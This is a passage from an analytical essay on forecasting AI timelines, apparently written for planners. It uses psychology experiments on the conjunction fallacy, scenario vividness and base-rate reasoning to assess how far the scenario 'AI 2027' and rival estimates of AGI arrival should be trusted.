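which he rounded to 2%. Trump went on to win the nomination. That alone proves little, because events with a 2% chance do happen. The better evidence came in the spring of 2016, when Trump had passed four stages. Two stages at 50% would have left him a 25% chance, but prediction markets gave him 74%, equivalent to roughly 90% for one stage and 80% for the other.

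Yudkowsky's first criticism is that Silver probably imagined the Trump of August 2015 in the later stages. A candidate who has survived four stages has shown he is stronger than he seemed, so the later probabilities should be higher. With invented figures of 50%, 70%, 80% and 85% for the first four stages, then 90% and 80% for the last two, the combined probability is 17%, about ten times Silver's figure. Even people who know to make this adjustment find it hard, because imagining a surprise changes their minds less than experiencing one.

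Yudkowsky also faults critics for ignoring other routes to an outcome, which leads them to treat optional stages as necessary, and for avoiding extreme probabilities. Avoiding extreme probabilities can make any outcome look unlikely if it is split into enough stages. An outcome with an 80% chance, split into 20 successive stages, needs an average of almost 99% per stage. A critic who never goes above 95% will arrive at 36% at most, or 13% if the same outcome is split into 40 stages.

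The example of 20 steps at 90% each is easy to misuse in this way. The resulting 12% is the chance that a particular story happens in full, including the leak to a newspaper and the 6–4 vote. Superintelligence doesn't need every one of those steps, so a critic can't take 12% as its probability. Many of the steps it does need would also make one another more likely. For example, an AI good enough to automate programming would probably have come from methods that also help with other research.

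Yudkowsky's second target was Jeff Kaufman, who had multiplied the probabilities of a long list of conditions to estimate the chance that cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later, would work. Yudkowsky called the result "absolutely ridiculous and egregious". Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (jefftk, 2016) that he had made each probability conditional on the earlier ones, and had said so in a footnote. He wrote that he had also looked for other routes and found none with a serious chance. By his account, he had set a threshold beforehand and would have signed up if the estimate had come out above it, so he was not a sceptic looking for reasons to say no.

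Kaufman accepted part of the criticism. In his first version, various kinds of "other" failure added up to a 75% chance of things going wrong, which he later corrected. He also agreed that it is very hard to imagine having already seen several surprising successes. This matters for cryonics, a commenter on Yudkowsky's post explained, because success in the first few steps would most likely mean that cryonics had become a large and successful industry, which would improve the odds of nearly every later step.

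Still, Kaufman makes the stronger case about the method. Businesses routinely estimate how many visitors to a website will become customers by multiplying the share who get past each step, and he reports that this works much better than guessing the total. Listing the steps also helps against the planning fallacy, a weakness Harms found in *AI 2027*. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post quoted a Good Judgment Project participant as saying that its top forecasters used the technique all the time. Yudkowsky goes too far in advising people never to reason this way, and his list of errors is more useful as a checklist for those who do.

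### Probabilities for the claims that matter

Planners need probabilities only for the claims in *AI 2027* that would, if true, change what they should do. The two sides could therefore agree to stop arguing about the probability of the scenario as a whole.

For an official in charge of security, one such claim is that somebody steals a leading company's weights by the end of 2028. The month and the thief's nationality matter only if they call for different defences. To estimate the chance, the official can list the routes. Suppose Chinese spies have a 15% chance of succeeding, spies from another country 5%, criminals 5% and a disgruntled employee 10%. If these are independent, the chance of at least one theft is

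1 − (0.85 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.9) = 31%.

This respects the defenders' point about many routes, and it leaves out the burdensome details.

Other claims do require multiplying the probabilities of their steps. A treaty to slow AI down works only if China accepts it and inspectors can then find most of the chips. If China has a 40% chance of accepting, and inspectors would then have a 50% chance of finding most of the chips, the chance of both is 20%. The treaty's chance of working can't be higher than that unless it could work without China or without inspections. Details the treaty doesn't depend on, such as the month it is signed, don't lower its chance of working.

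The official must still decide how broadly to state a claim. "AI will cause security problems" is nearly certain but doesn't help the official decide what to buy. "Chinese spies will steal Agent-2 in February 2027" is specific enough to act on but will almost certainly turn out false. A claim about any theft by the end of 2028 is broader than the second and narrower than the first. The official can judge whether it is narrow enough by asking whether a narrower version would change the budget.

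## Whether vivid detail distorts judgment

Breaking *AI 2027* into separate claims helps an official only if they can judge each claim sensibly. Someone who has just read about Chinese spies copying Agent-2 may think a theft is more likely than they did before, and they will find it hard to tell whether they learned something or were just swayed by the story.

A story can affect a reader's estimates through its detail (the extra events it includes), how easy those events are to imagine, and vivid wording. *AI 2027* has all three, so critics tend to treat them as one problem, but psychologists have found rather different results for each.

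### The forecasters in Istanbul

The best-known experiment on detail took place in July 1982 at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, where Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 participants (*Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, 1983). Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would suspend relations that year.

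On average, the forecasters gave the break alone a probability of 0.14%, and the invasion and the break together 0.47%. By the conjunction rule, the second figure shouldn't be higher than the first, but it was more than three times as high. The forecasters made the same mistake about oil, and 245 Canadian students made it about a flood.

| Who answered | Outcome alone | Outcome with a cause |
|---|---|---|
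| Forecasters | US–Soviet break: 0.14% | Invasion of Poland and a break: 0.47% |
| Forecasters | 30% drop in US oil consumption: 0.22% | Dramatic rise in oil prices and a 30% drop: 0.36% |
| Students | Flood drowning over 1,000 people somewhere in North America: 2.2% | California earthquake causing a flood that drowns over 1,000: 3.1% |

These averages are geometric means, which stop a few very high answers from dominating the result.

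The differences are large as ratios but small in percentage points. Respondents chose from nine categories, including 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 2% and 5%, and in all three cases the average moved by less than one category. A planner who would buy a security programme only if the chance was above 5% would have made the same decision with either figure. The experiment shows that detail can push estimates in the wrong direction, but not that it can raise an estimate from 5% to 50%.

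### Why a cause makes an outcome seem likelier

Tversky and Kahneman thought people find it more natural to judge whether a cause would produce an effect than to judge how likely both are to happen. Suppose a forecaster gives an invasion a 1% chance and thinks it would lead to a break in relations 30% of the time. The chance of both is 0.3%. But the forecaster has just been thinking about the 30%, so their estimate for both ends up too high. This can happen even if they understand the question.

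One study tested whether a causal link between two details leads people to misjudge how likely they are to occur together. It asked 115 students whether a man picked at random from a health survey was more likely to have had a heart attack, or to have had a heart attack and be over 55. The second option can't be more likely, but 58% chose it. When the question was changed so that Mr F. had the heart attack and Mr G., an unrelated man, was over 55, only 29% made the mistake, because Mr G.'s age does nothing to explain Mr F.'s heart attack. The errors that remained suggest that some people get these questions wrong for other reasons.

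Like a cause, a motive can make an act seem more likely. In another question, students read about a businessman under police investigation and ranked possible findings by likelihood. When one finding was that he had killed an employee, 23% ranked it as more likely than his being a drug addict. When the finding was that he had killed an employee to stop him talking to the police, 50% did. From several such problems, Tversky and Kahneman concluded that a motive tends to make an act seem more likely if the motive explains the act well, is fairly likely in itself, and doesn't come to mind without prompting.

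Good scenario writers look for believable causes that many readers would not have thought of. The theft in *AI 2027* is such a cause, and it helps explain why OpenBrain is afraid to slow down. It may therefore make the later race seem more probable than it would if the scenario simply stated that companies will race.

Tversky and Kahneman still thought that scenarios could stimulate the imagination, show that an outcome is feasible and help to set limits on its probability. They objected to making scenarios the main way of estimating probabilities, both because of the conjunction fallacy and because scenarios favour outcomes that follow from a series of likely steps over outcomes that can happen in many unlikely ways. The success of a careful plan, for example, can be told as one smooth story, while its failure could happen in many ways that each seem improbable.

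### What the forecasters may have meant

Each forecaster in Istanbul saw only one version of the question, so none of them contradicted themselves. Only the averages of the two groups were inconsistent. But the students in the heart attack experiment saw both options side by side, and most still chose the wrong one, so the mistake doesn't depend on separating people into groups.

A more serious objection is that mentioning the invasion may have reminded people of a real way that a break in relations could happen. Tversky and Kahneman describe the California earthquake as a similar reminder of how a flood might happen. If so, the group that saw the longer question may have given the better estimate, and the other group's 0.14% may have been too low. Neither the invasion nor the break happened in 1983, but that gives little reason to prefer one estimate over the other because both were so small.

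An official who raises a risk estimate after reading *AI 2027* may simply have learned about a danger. It would be a mistake, though, to rate the theft of an AI model by Chinese spies as more likely than its theft by anyone.

Other critics blame the wording of the questions. Most of this debate concerns Linda, a fictional woman whom Tversky and Kahneman described as outspoken, bright and deeply concerned about discrimination. Most people rank "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" as more probable than "bank teller". Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999) argued in *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited* that these people may be reasoning sensibly about a different question. If "probable" has its mathematical meaning, Linda's description is irrelevant, because two things can't be more probable together than either is alone. But people usually assume that a speaker gives them information for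 a reason, so they take "probable" to mean something like "plausible".

To test this, Hertwig and Gigerenzer gave the problem to 18 students in Munich, and 15 made the usual mistake. They then asked the students to explain the word "probability" to an imaginary person who wasn't a native speaker of German. The students offered 39 paraphrases, only seven of them mathematical. Of the 15 who had made the mistake, 12 gave no mathematical paraphrase. The sample was tiny, and the students explained the word only after answering, so some may have been justifying their answers. The argument also applies less well to the forecasters in Istanbul, who worked with forecasts for a living and chose from a list of percentages.

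A minister who calls *AI 2027* "quite probable" may only mean that the plot makes sense. Planners can make the question clearer by asking how many out of 100 similar situations would turn out that way. People confuse a coherent story with a probable one less often when asked for frequencies.

The word "and" is ambiguous too, since "bank tellers and feminists" could mean everyone in either group. Ralph Hertwig and Daniel Kahneman, who disagreed about this, ran experiments together in 2001, with Barbara Mellers as referee, and got mixed results. Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021) repeated the work with 1,032 people in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*. They asked different groups how many of 100 people like Linda fitted each description, and did the same for James, a rebellious college dropout from a family of artists.

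| Description | Average answer out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Linda: bank tellers | 9.9 |
| Linda: bank tellers and feminists | 18.8 |
| Linda: bank tellers and are feminists | 19.6 |
| James: Republicans | 18.4 |
| James: Republicans and artists | 15.2 |
| James: Republicans and are artists | 15.6 |

The phrase "and are" leaves little doubt that each person must belong to both groups, yet it made almost no difference, so the ambiguity of "and" doesn't explain the result for Linda. There was no conjunction fallacy for James, though his description was just as colourful. A critic of *AI 2027* therefore can't assume that its details mislead readers just because Linda's did.

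### Judgments with money at stake

Bets avoid some of these problems with language, because people can choose between them without interpreting the word "probability". Tversky and Kahneman described a die with four green faces and two red ones, and asked people which of several sequences they would bet on. The options included red-green-red-red-red and the same sequence with an extra green at the start. The shorter sequence is the better bet because it appears whenever the longer one does. Yet 62% of those who imagined the bet chose the longer one, apparently because it looked more typical of a mostly green die. Betting with real money did not eliminate the mistake. But when the researchers gave another 88 students the arguments for each sequence, 76% picked the correct one.

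Marshall and Meins (2026) used a game with poker chips in *Probability errors in adults' and children's decision-making*. In one version, a single player has two blue chips out of ten. A rival team has two members, one with two blue chips out of ten and the other with eight. The single player wins by drawing a blue chip, but both members of the team must draw one. The single player's chance is 20%, and the team's is 0.2 × 0.8, or 16%. In an earlier study with a game of this type, 29% of adults backed the team when the single player was unlikely to win, compared with 9% when the single player was likely to win.

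Adults who made more mistakes with the chips also tended to make more when judging people like Linda. When Marshall and Meins then asked 76 adults to think aloud, they made fewer mistakes about people but not about chips. Officials might therefore make fewer mistakes about a scenario if they talk through their reasoning, though judging a stranger's character is very different from judging whether AI companies will race.

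*Political Identity and Conjunction Fallacy* (Miao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) covers political forecasts, which are closer to the subject of this report. Just before the 2024 presidential election, 1,148 Americans priced bets that each paid $5 if a certain event happened. The event was a Trump or Harris victory, a change in unemployment or in the country's health ranking, or a victory combined with one of those changes. The same people priced both the single events and the combinations, so the objection about separate groups in Istanbul doesn't apply.

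Participants often priced a combination of events above at least one of its parts. They did this 44% of the time when the combination paired their own candidate's victory with good economic or health news, and 33% of the time when it paired the victory with bad news. For the opposing candidate, the pattern reversed, to 42% with bad news and 32% with good. The gap was larger when people stated probabilities instead of prices. They then rated the combination above one of its parts over 60% of the time when it suited their politics and about 30% of the time when it didn't. The gap disappeared when the researchers replaced the news with whether a figure would be odd or even.

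The totals call for caution because careless answers also count as mistakes on this measure. Miao and colleagues calculate that people who priced the bets at random would produce a mistake rate of nearly 60%. They take this as a sign that random error doesn't fully explain their results, but it could still account for much of a 33% rate.

The gap between the two kinds of combination is better evidence, though some of it may not reflect distorted judgment. A Democrat who expects Harris to reduce unemployment can reasonably price "Harris wins and unemployment falls" only a little below "Harris wins". A small pricing error will then more often put the combination above "Harris wins" alone. The effect on prices was also close to zero among Republicans, and the researchers attribute it partly to taste rather than belief.

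If the same tendency applies to AI, readers will overestimate the probability of stories in which everything fits what they already think. Someone who distrusts AI companies may find it natural that the companies are reckless, the government is weak and the machines are hostile. A sceptic may find it just as natural that AI disappoints, investors panic and the laboratories close. Each story combines several claims, so its probability is the chance that all of them are true together.

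### Imagining an event and describing it vividly

Imagining an outcome can make it seem more likely, even without added events or new information. In a study published in 1978, the psychologist John Carroll had people imagine either Gerald Ford or Jimmy Carter winning the 1976 American presidential election. They then tended to rate the victory they had imagined as more likely.

Steven Sherman, Robert Cialdini and their colleagues found in 1985 that imagining an event can make it seem more or less likely, depending on how easy it is to imagine. Students who imagined catching an invented disease thought they were more likely to catch it if the symptoms were familiar, such as headaches and aching muscles, but less likely if the symptoms were hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver. They apparently took their difficulty in picturing the illness as a sign that it wouldn't happen.

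*AI 2027* could therefore distort readers' judgment in opposite directions in different chapters. Most people can picture a spy stealing files or a whistleblower calling a newspaper, but few can picture 300,000 copies of Agent-4 making a year's progress every week. A reader who judges how likely an event is by how easily they can imagine it may overestimate the chance of the theft and underestimate the chance of the acceleration in research, which most of the story's later events depend on.

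People who write scenarios face a similar risk. In *Decision making and planning under low levels of predictability*, a review of scenario planning, Wright and Goodwin warn that imagining a chain of events, each causing the next, makes the whole chain seem more likely than the probabilities of its steps justify. Writing a scenario may therefore make people too confident that they can foresee the future. Wright and Goodwin suggest writing several scenarios with different chains of causes.

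Reading a second scenario can also distort judgment. *Using Scenarios to Forecast Outcomes of a Refugee Crisis* (Wicke, Dhami and colleagues, 2019) describes earlier research on a "scenario-dilution effect", in which people who read a second scenario move their forecasts too far in its direction. The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* may therefore overcorrect the impression left by the race ending. Some readers may conclude that a few months' delay would probably be enough, which the authors don't believe.

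The effect of vivid wording is separate from the effect of adding events. To measure it, researchers have to give people the same events in lively and in plain prose. The experiments in Istanbul used two dry versions of a question, one with an extra event, so they didn't test vividness. When Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson reviewed laboratory studies of vividness in 1982, they found surprisingly little support for the common belief that vivid information is more persuasive. Scott Alexander's prose may have mattered mainly because it persuaded people to read *AI 2027* to the end.

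### Tetlock's experts and the break-up of Canada

Philip Tetlock tested whether working through scenarios improves experts' forecasts. Consultants had promised that imagining a wider range of futures would make people less overconfident. According to Econlib's 2006 summary of the results, he asked political experts to think through ways Canada might break up, and ran a similar exercise on the Japanese economy.

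Before the exercise, the experts' probabilities for the possible outcomes added up to about 100%, as they should. Afterwards, the average total for Canada was 158%. Each outcome seemed more believable as the experts worked out its details, but they didn't lower their estimates for the others.

An error of this size could change a decision. Suppose an official works through three futures for AI and gives the fast one 60%, the gradual one 65% and the stall 33%, which also adds up to 158%. Scaling the numbers to total 100% reduces the fast future to 38%. In the invented example of three security policies, the official would choose the crash programme if the fast future had a 60% chance, but the staged programme if it had a 38% chance.

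The experts who made the worst errors were "foxes" who specialised in the country concerned. Foxes draw on many ideas and usually forecast better than "hedgehogs", who rely on one big theory, but in this exercise the hedgehogs did better because they dismissed the stranger possibilities. The specialist foxes probably knew enough to make almost any future sound convincing. This is worrying for AI, where governments would naturally ask open-minded specialists to write and judge the scenarios.

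The experts also became less accurate, because they raised their estimates for events that didn't happen. This is weaker evidence of distortion than their probabilities adding up to 158%, which is a mistake whatever happens to Canada. Canada stayed together, so any exercise that made people take its break-up more seriously was bound to look harmful. The same exercise on the Soviet Union in 1988 might have made experts more accurate.

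The scenario training that Tetlock later helped to develop for the Good Judgment Project improved forecasts instead. One likely reason is that it taught people to check that their probabilities added up to 100%. This check takes about a minute and would be useful to anyone who uses *AI 2027* alongside other scenarios.

### When a list of routes lowers the estimate

Detail can also make an outcome seem less likely. Uma Karmarkar and Daniella Kupor reported in 2023 that people often lower their estimate of a risk when they see a list of the ways it could happen, each with its own small probability. They called this the Unlikelihood Effect and found it in 13 experiments.

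In one experiment by Karmarkar and Kupor, all participants read that people had a 58% chance of catching an infection from a flea bite. Some read that all of this risk came from one kind of flea. Others saw it divided among seven kinds, with 8% from one, 10% from another and so on. The second group rated the infection as less likely, although the total was the same. Karmarkar and Kupor thought the small numbers made the infection seem unlikely.

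Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves (2024), in *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect*, reanalysed the data and found a simpler explanation for much of the effect. In most of the experiments, the majority answered close to the correct total, and a small group gave very low answers. When Ingendahl and colleagues repeated the flea experiment and asked people to explain their answers, some had averaged the seven probabilities, which gives about 8%, instead of adding them. Those who mentioned the 58% in their explanations showed no effect.

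They then tried to correct the mistake. In the flea experiment, a pie chart greatly reduced the effect, and a practice sum beforehand removed it. But with 21 routes that added up to 96%, a strong effect remained despite the pie chart, and with two routes, of 46% and 40%, the practice sum only roughly halved the effect. Poor arithmetic therefore explains part of the Unlikelihood Effect, but perhaps not all of it.

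This is a practical problem for anyone who estimates a risk by listing the ways it could happen. In the earlier example of a theft of model weights, the four routes had chances of 15%, 5%, 5% and 10%, and the chance of at least one theft was 31%. A minister who glances at the list and averages it will remember about 9%. An adviser should put the combined chance first and repeat it after the list.

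Tetlock's experts made the opposite mistake, probably because they had a different task. They had to estimate the probability of each future themselves, and their estimates were all too high. The people in the flea experiment received the probabilities and only had to combine them.

Listing the different forms an event could take, even without numbers, can also make it seem less likely. *Unpacking Unpacking* (Redden and Frederick, 2011) found in six studies that this often happened, especially when people could already think of the details easily. The extra detail made the event feel more complicated, which people took as a sign that it was improbable. Earlier researchers had found that such lists make an event seem more likely.

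Together with the experiments on causes and motives, this suggests that *AI 2027* may affect experts and newcomers differently. A newcomer learns from the story that spies might steal a model, which makes a close race between the United States and China easier to believe. A security researcher who has long worried about such thefts learns nothing from the example and may find the race less believable because the story has so many parts.

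### An experiment with AI 2027

None of these experiments used *AI 2027* or any other AI scenario, and most used descriptions only a few sentences long. Their results may not apply to a long story with five technical supplements.

Asking people for their estimates before and after they read *AI 2027* would not show whether its vivid detail distorts judgment. If the average estimated probability that model weights would be stolen rose from 15% to 30%, the story might have misled readers or taught them how poor security is. People who choose to read a long scenario about AI are also unlikely to be typical.

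A better experiment would assign people at random to one of four texts:

1. an article on an unrelated subject
2. a plain summary of the scenario's main claims and the evidence for them
3. the same summary with a dry list of specific events, such as the leak in October and the 6–4 vote
4. the same claims, evidence and events told as a story

Everyone would estimate the chance of a theft by the end of 2028, and of several other checkable events, before reading, straight afterwards and a month later. Comparing estimates made after the summary with those made after the unrelated article would show the effect of the evidence. The list of events should not change the theft estimates any further, because neither the vote nor the leak is evidence about security. If it did, detail would be distorting people's judgment. Any difference between the effects of the list and the story would come from the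 storytelling, including how easy the events are to imagine. Separating the effect of the storytelling from that of vivid wording would require a fifth text that tells the same story in plain prose.

The experiment would need a lot of people. If estimates typically vary by 25 percentage points (their standard deviation) and researchers want an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of 5 points, each group needs about

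2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (25 ÷ 5)² = 392 people,

or nearly 1,600 for the first four texts. That is more than Miao and colleagues recruited for their election bets, but not by much. Finding 1,600 officials would be far harder, so researchers would probably have to start with the general public and then check the main result on a smaller group of planners.

Researchers could also randomly assign people to read either a detailed story in which AI develops quickly or an equally detailed one in which it develops slowly. Suppose the first group gave an average 60% chance of superintelligence by 2030, while the second gave an average 70% chance that it would arrive later or never. The groups would have started with similar views, yet their averages would add up to 130% instead of 100%. Each story might contain good arguments, but a planner who had read only one would have reason to read the other before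 spending any money.

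## Which base rate applies to AI

An official who wants to start from a base rate first has to choose a reference class. The claim that AGI will arrive by the end of 2029 could be compared with earlier predictions about AI, the spread of electricity, large projects that finished late, or the last few years of progress in AI. These comparisons give very different answers, so the choice of reference class has to be justified before the base rate is useful.

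Choosing a base rate for AI is like pricing life insurance for a 50-year-old smoker who runs marathons. The insurer has to choose among the death rates of 50-year-olds, smokers and marathon runners, which all differ. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach described this "problem of the reference class" in 1949. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) argues that it isn't really a problem and connects the choice of class to the forecaster's goals. But forecasters can't check their choice for AGI against a record of past cases, as an insurer can with past deaths.

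### Counting years or counting effort

The simplest base rate for AGI counts the failures so far. It uses a rule that the mathematician Laplace devised to estimate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow, given only that it has risen on each of the last N days. Laplace assumed that the chance of a sunrise is the same every day and that, at the start, every value of that chance between 0 and 1 was equally likely. The rule gives a probability of (N + 1) ÷ (N + 2), as if there had been two extra days, one with a sunrise and one without.

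For AGI, the repeated event is failure. AI research began as a field in 1956, so by the end of 2026 it has had 70 years without AGI. The chance of another failure in 2027 is 71/72. If 2027 fails too, the chance for 2028 is 72/73, and then 73/74 for 2029. The chance of three more failures is

71/72 × 72/73 × 73/74 = 71/74 = 96%,

which leaves about a 4% chance of AGI within three years.

A trial can also be a year of work by one researcher instead of a calendar year. If researchers have put in 500,000 such years since 1956 and will put in another 500,000 by the end of 2029, the fractions cancel in the same way and leave 500,001 ÷ 1,000,001, so the chance of AGI is about 50%. These figures are invented, but cumulative effort does double in three years if annual effort has long been growing by 26% a year. Any other large total that doubles would give the same result.

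Two forecasters could agree on every fact about AI, including the growth in research, and still give probabilities of 4% and 50%, only because they disagree on whether 1960, when few people were working on AI, should count as much as 2026 in the base rate.

Effort seems a better measure than calendar time, since AI progress depends on researchers' work. But the 50% also assumes that each researcher-year has the same chance of success, however many came before it. If ideas get harder to find, it may make more sense to treat each doubling of cumulative effort as one trial. If there have been 15 doublings since the early days (another invented figure), the chance that the next one succeeds is 1/17, or about 6%.

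A more basic fault of Laplace's rule is that it gives the first trial a 50% chance of success, before any failures. Someone who used it in 1956 would have put the chance of AGI within ten years at 91%. In the researcher-year version, the first researcher had an even chance of building AGI within a year. The 4% and the 50% therefore show how much the choice matters, but neither is a good forecast.

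### Davidson's semi-informative priors

*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) kept the idea of counting failures but replaced the 50% starting probability. Davidson imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956 and received only annual reports on the time, researchers and computing power devoted to AI, plus the news that AGI had not arrived. He asked what that person should believe about when it would arrive.

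To set the chance of AGI in the first year, Davidson looked at broader classes, such as ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build, and developments that transform work and society. He settled on a range from one in 1,000 to one in 100, with a central estimate of one in 300. After n years without AGI, the chance for the next year is then 1 ÷ (300 + n), compared with 1 ÷ (2 + n) under Laplace's rule. Using this formula instead of Laplace's rule lowered the chance of AGI by 2036 from 20% to 4%. For the three years from 2027 to 2029, it gives 0.8%.

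He then repeated the calculation, counting percentage increases in research effort or computing power as the trials. Both were growing fast, so many more trials would take place before 2036.

| What counts as a trial | Low first chance | Central | High | High, counting from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| Research effort | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| Computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

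Davidson's overall estimate for 2036 was about 8%, and other inputs he found plausible gave estimates from 1% to 18%. He described the inputs as highly subjective and published a tool so that readers could enter their own.

The long run of failures matters little in this framework. If the chance of success in the first year is one in 300, the chance of AGI within 16 years is 5% when nobody has tried before and 4% after 64 years of failure. Someone who gives a much lower figure can't justify it by those 64 years, and must have expected from the start that AGI would take many centuries.

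One reader of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, a summary on the forum LessWrong, called the approach useless because research has no clear "first trial" with a sensible probability. Davidson had anticipated part of this objection. He argued that the trials need not be real, since the same formulas describe a spread of guesses about how much total effort AGI requires, though someone still has to supply those guesses.

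Davidson offered his result as a starting point, to adjust with evidence about how close AI had come. That evidence has since changed a great deal. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel remarks that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems, some of the hardest in mathematics, but can't edit his videos. Davidson's starting point leaves out such evidence because it assumes a person in isolation since 1956, but a planner in 2026 has no reason to ignore it.

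Sarma and colleagues note that even without such evidence, allowing for the rapid growth in computing power moves the framework's central dates from the middle of the century to as early as the 2030s. They value the framework mainly as a check on detailed models of AI progress, which may all share the same mistake. Davidson has moved on to studying mechanisms. At Forethought, a research organisation, he argued in September 2026 that data shortages would slow but not prevent an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI faster and faster.

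### Ninety-five predictions

Sceptics often compare *AI 2027* with the many earlier claims that human-level AI was coming soon. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) examined 95 such predictions made since 1950. The predicted dates were often 50 years apart, but 34 of the 95 fell between 16 and 25 years after the prediction. The 15 predictions whose dates had passed looked much the same. A popular explanation is that a date that far off is near enough to make the work seem important but too distant to embarrass forecasters during their current careers. Armstrong and Sotala found no support for another popular theory, that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. Only 12 of 55 forecasters chose a date within five years of the end of their expected lifespan.

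The paper's best-known finding, that experts and non-experts made similar predictions, was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that the column Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used to identify experts recorded how each person had arrived at the prediction. Some people, including the futurist Ray Kurzweil, were therefore in both groups. Both researchers agreed with her. In Armstrong's recount, 54% of predictions by people working specifically on AGI fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% for other AI researchers.

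Everyone who predicted AGI by a date now past was wrong. That would be equally true on the day before AGI arrived, so the 100% failure rate is little help in estimating when it will arrive. The record is a better reason to put wide margins around any date, especially one based on intuition. Some predictions also can't be judged yet. Someone who made the usual prediction in 2012, that AGI was 16 to 25 years away, expected it between 2028 and 2037.

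*AI 2027* is also unusual in this class because its forecast date was less than three years away, soon enough that most of its writers could still be held accountable for it.

### Inventions, projects and revolutions

Earlier general-purpose technologies took decades to change the economy. The first power stations opened in the 1880s, but electric motors supplied only about half the power in American factories by 1920, partly because owners had to redesign the buildings. This history is a reasonable guide to when AI will transform hospitals, but a poor one to how quickly an AI company will adopt its own programming tools, the step that matters most in *AI 2027*.

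The reference class of large projects suggests adding time to a forecast's schedule. If similar projects take 50% longer than planned (an invented figure), the 32 months between the publication of *AI 2027* and the arrival of superintelligence in its scenario become 48, which moves the date to April 2029. But finished projects are mostly things that people already knew how to build. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish "grind", which outsiders can often schedule fairly well, from insight, which nobody can schedule. Their example of insight was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. If AGI needs an idea that nobody has had yet, adding a percentage for overruns won't predict when it will arrive.

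Economic history can make a sudden change look less strange, and the economist Robin Hanson built a model in which the world is due for another revolution like farming and industry. Two such revolutions in roughly 12,000 years imply a 0.05% chance of another in any three-year period. Measuring time in doublings of the world economy instead of years makes the next revolution look much closer, because the economy now doubles in decades and once took centuries. With only two past cases, the estimate depends almost entirely on the choice of unit.

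Armstrong and Sotala suggest testing such a model by imagining that history had gone slightly differently. If the industrial revolution depended on an accident, Hanson's regular pattern is a coincidence. Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, did better on this test because it seemed to need little more than a market economy and no major catastrophes.

### Kokotajlo's case against the "outside view"

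In 2019 Kokotajlo had urged forecasters to use the outside view much more. Two years later, in *Taboo “Outside View”*, he asked people to stop using the phrase. He had noticed that they applied it to at least seven different things:

- calculating how often something happened in similar cases
- extending a trend
- averaging the results of several methods
- correcting for a suspected bias
- deferring to a large group, such as experts or markets
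- distrusting anything that sounds weird
- starting from a prior, which may be no more than intuition

People used "inside view" just as loosely, and one well-known model of AI timelines appeared on both of his lists. He guessed that only a fifth of uses of "outside view" involved a reference class.

Kokotajlo objected that calling the other methods "the outside view" makes them appear as rigorous as the first, which uses reference classes. Forecasting tournaments provide some evidence for reference classes, ideally with many cases that closely resemble the new one, but none for the feeling that superintelligence sounds like science fiction. He still thought every method on the list had its uses, and only wanted people to name the one they were using.

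A reviewer on the same page objected that people also misuse "truth" and "entropy", yet nobody wants to ban those words. Kokotajlo called the reviewer's milder advice, to consider saying something more specific, "very sensible", but stood by his own version. Another commenter used the two terms to mark a real difference between reasoning from patterns and reasoning from mechanisms. Most forecasters use them in much the same way, which does no harm if the speaker can also say which pattern they are reasoning from.

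By 2026 Kokotajlo was advising people to extrapolate trends and not to dismiss a conclusion because it resembles science fiction. The advice about science fiction is sound, because a forecast's resemblance to fiction isn't evidence for or against it. But the advice to extrapolate leaves open which trend to use.

### Which trend to extend

*The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025) raised this problem in response to short timelines. Ege Erdil, then at the research group Epoch AI, looked for a trend that would show when AI could do all the work that people can do remotely. He estimated that such work earns about $20 trillion a year worldwide, and asked when the annual revenue of Nvidia, which makes most AI chips, would reach that amount.

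If Nvidia's revenue kept growing at the same percentage rate, it would reach $20 trillion in seven or eight years. But since early 2023 the company had been adding a roughly constant amount, about $20 billion in annual revenue each quarter. At that pace, $80 billion a year, reaching $20 trillion would take 250 years. Erdil thought this was far too pessimistic and chose a curve between the two, which gave him a median of about 20 years. All three estimates use the same data, so the differences between them come mostly from his judgment about the shape of the curve.

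He used internet companies' revenue to show that growth trends slow down. It doubled every year in the 1990s, from under $1 billion to $800 billion. Ten more years of doubling would have taken it to about $800 trillion in 2010, more than ten times the size of the world economy. After inflation, it has doubled at most twice since 2000.

Extending a trend is therefore also a choice of reference class. It assumes that the next few years of AI will resemble the last few, when progress might instead slow, as the internet's growth did after 2000. Kokotajlo also expects the trend to change, but he thinks progress will speed up once AI takes over AI research.

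### Kokotajlo and Erdil in November 2026

Kokotajlo and Erdil discussed their forecasts on Patel's podcast in late November 2026. According to Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, they disagreed mainly about whether an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50% and Erdil put it at around 20%. In the conversation itself, Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind, said 10–20% over the next three years, a slightly longer period.

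Kokotajlo's and Erdil's forecasts were once much further apart. In *AI Timelines*, a written discussion from Kokotajlo's time at OpenAI, his median for AI that could do 99% of remote jobs was 4 years away, and Erdil's was 40. Erdil's median for full automation is now 2040. Others have changed their forecasts too. Patel expected superintelligence to take most of a decade until he looked at recent progress, including METR's evidence from inside Anthropic. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he predicts it by 2030.

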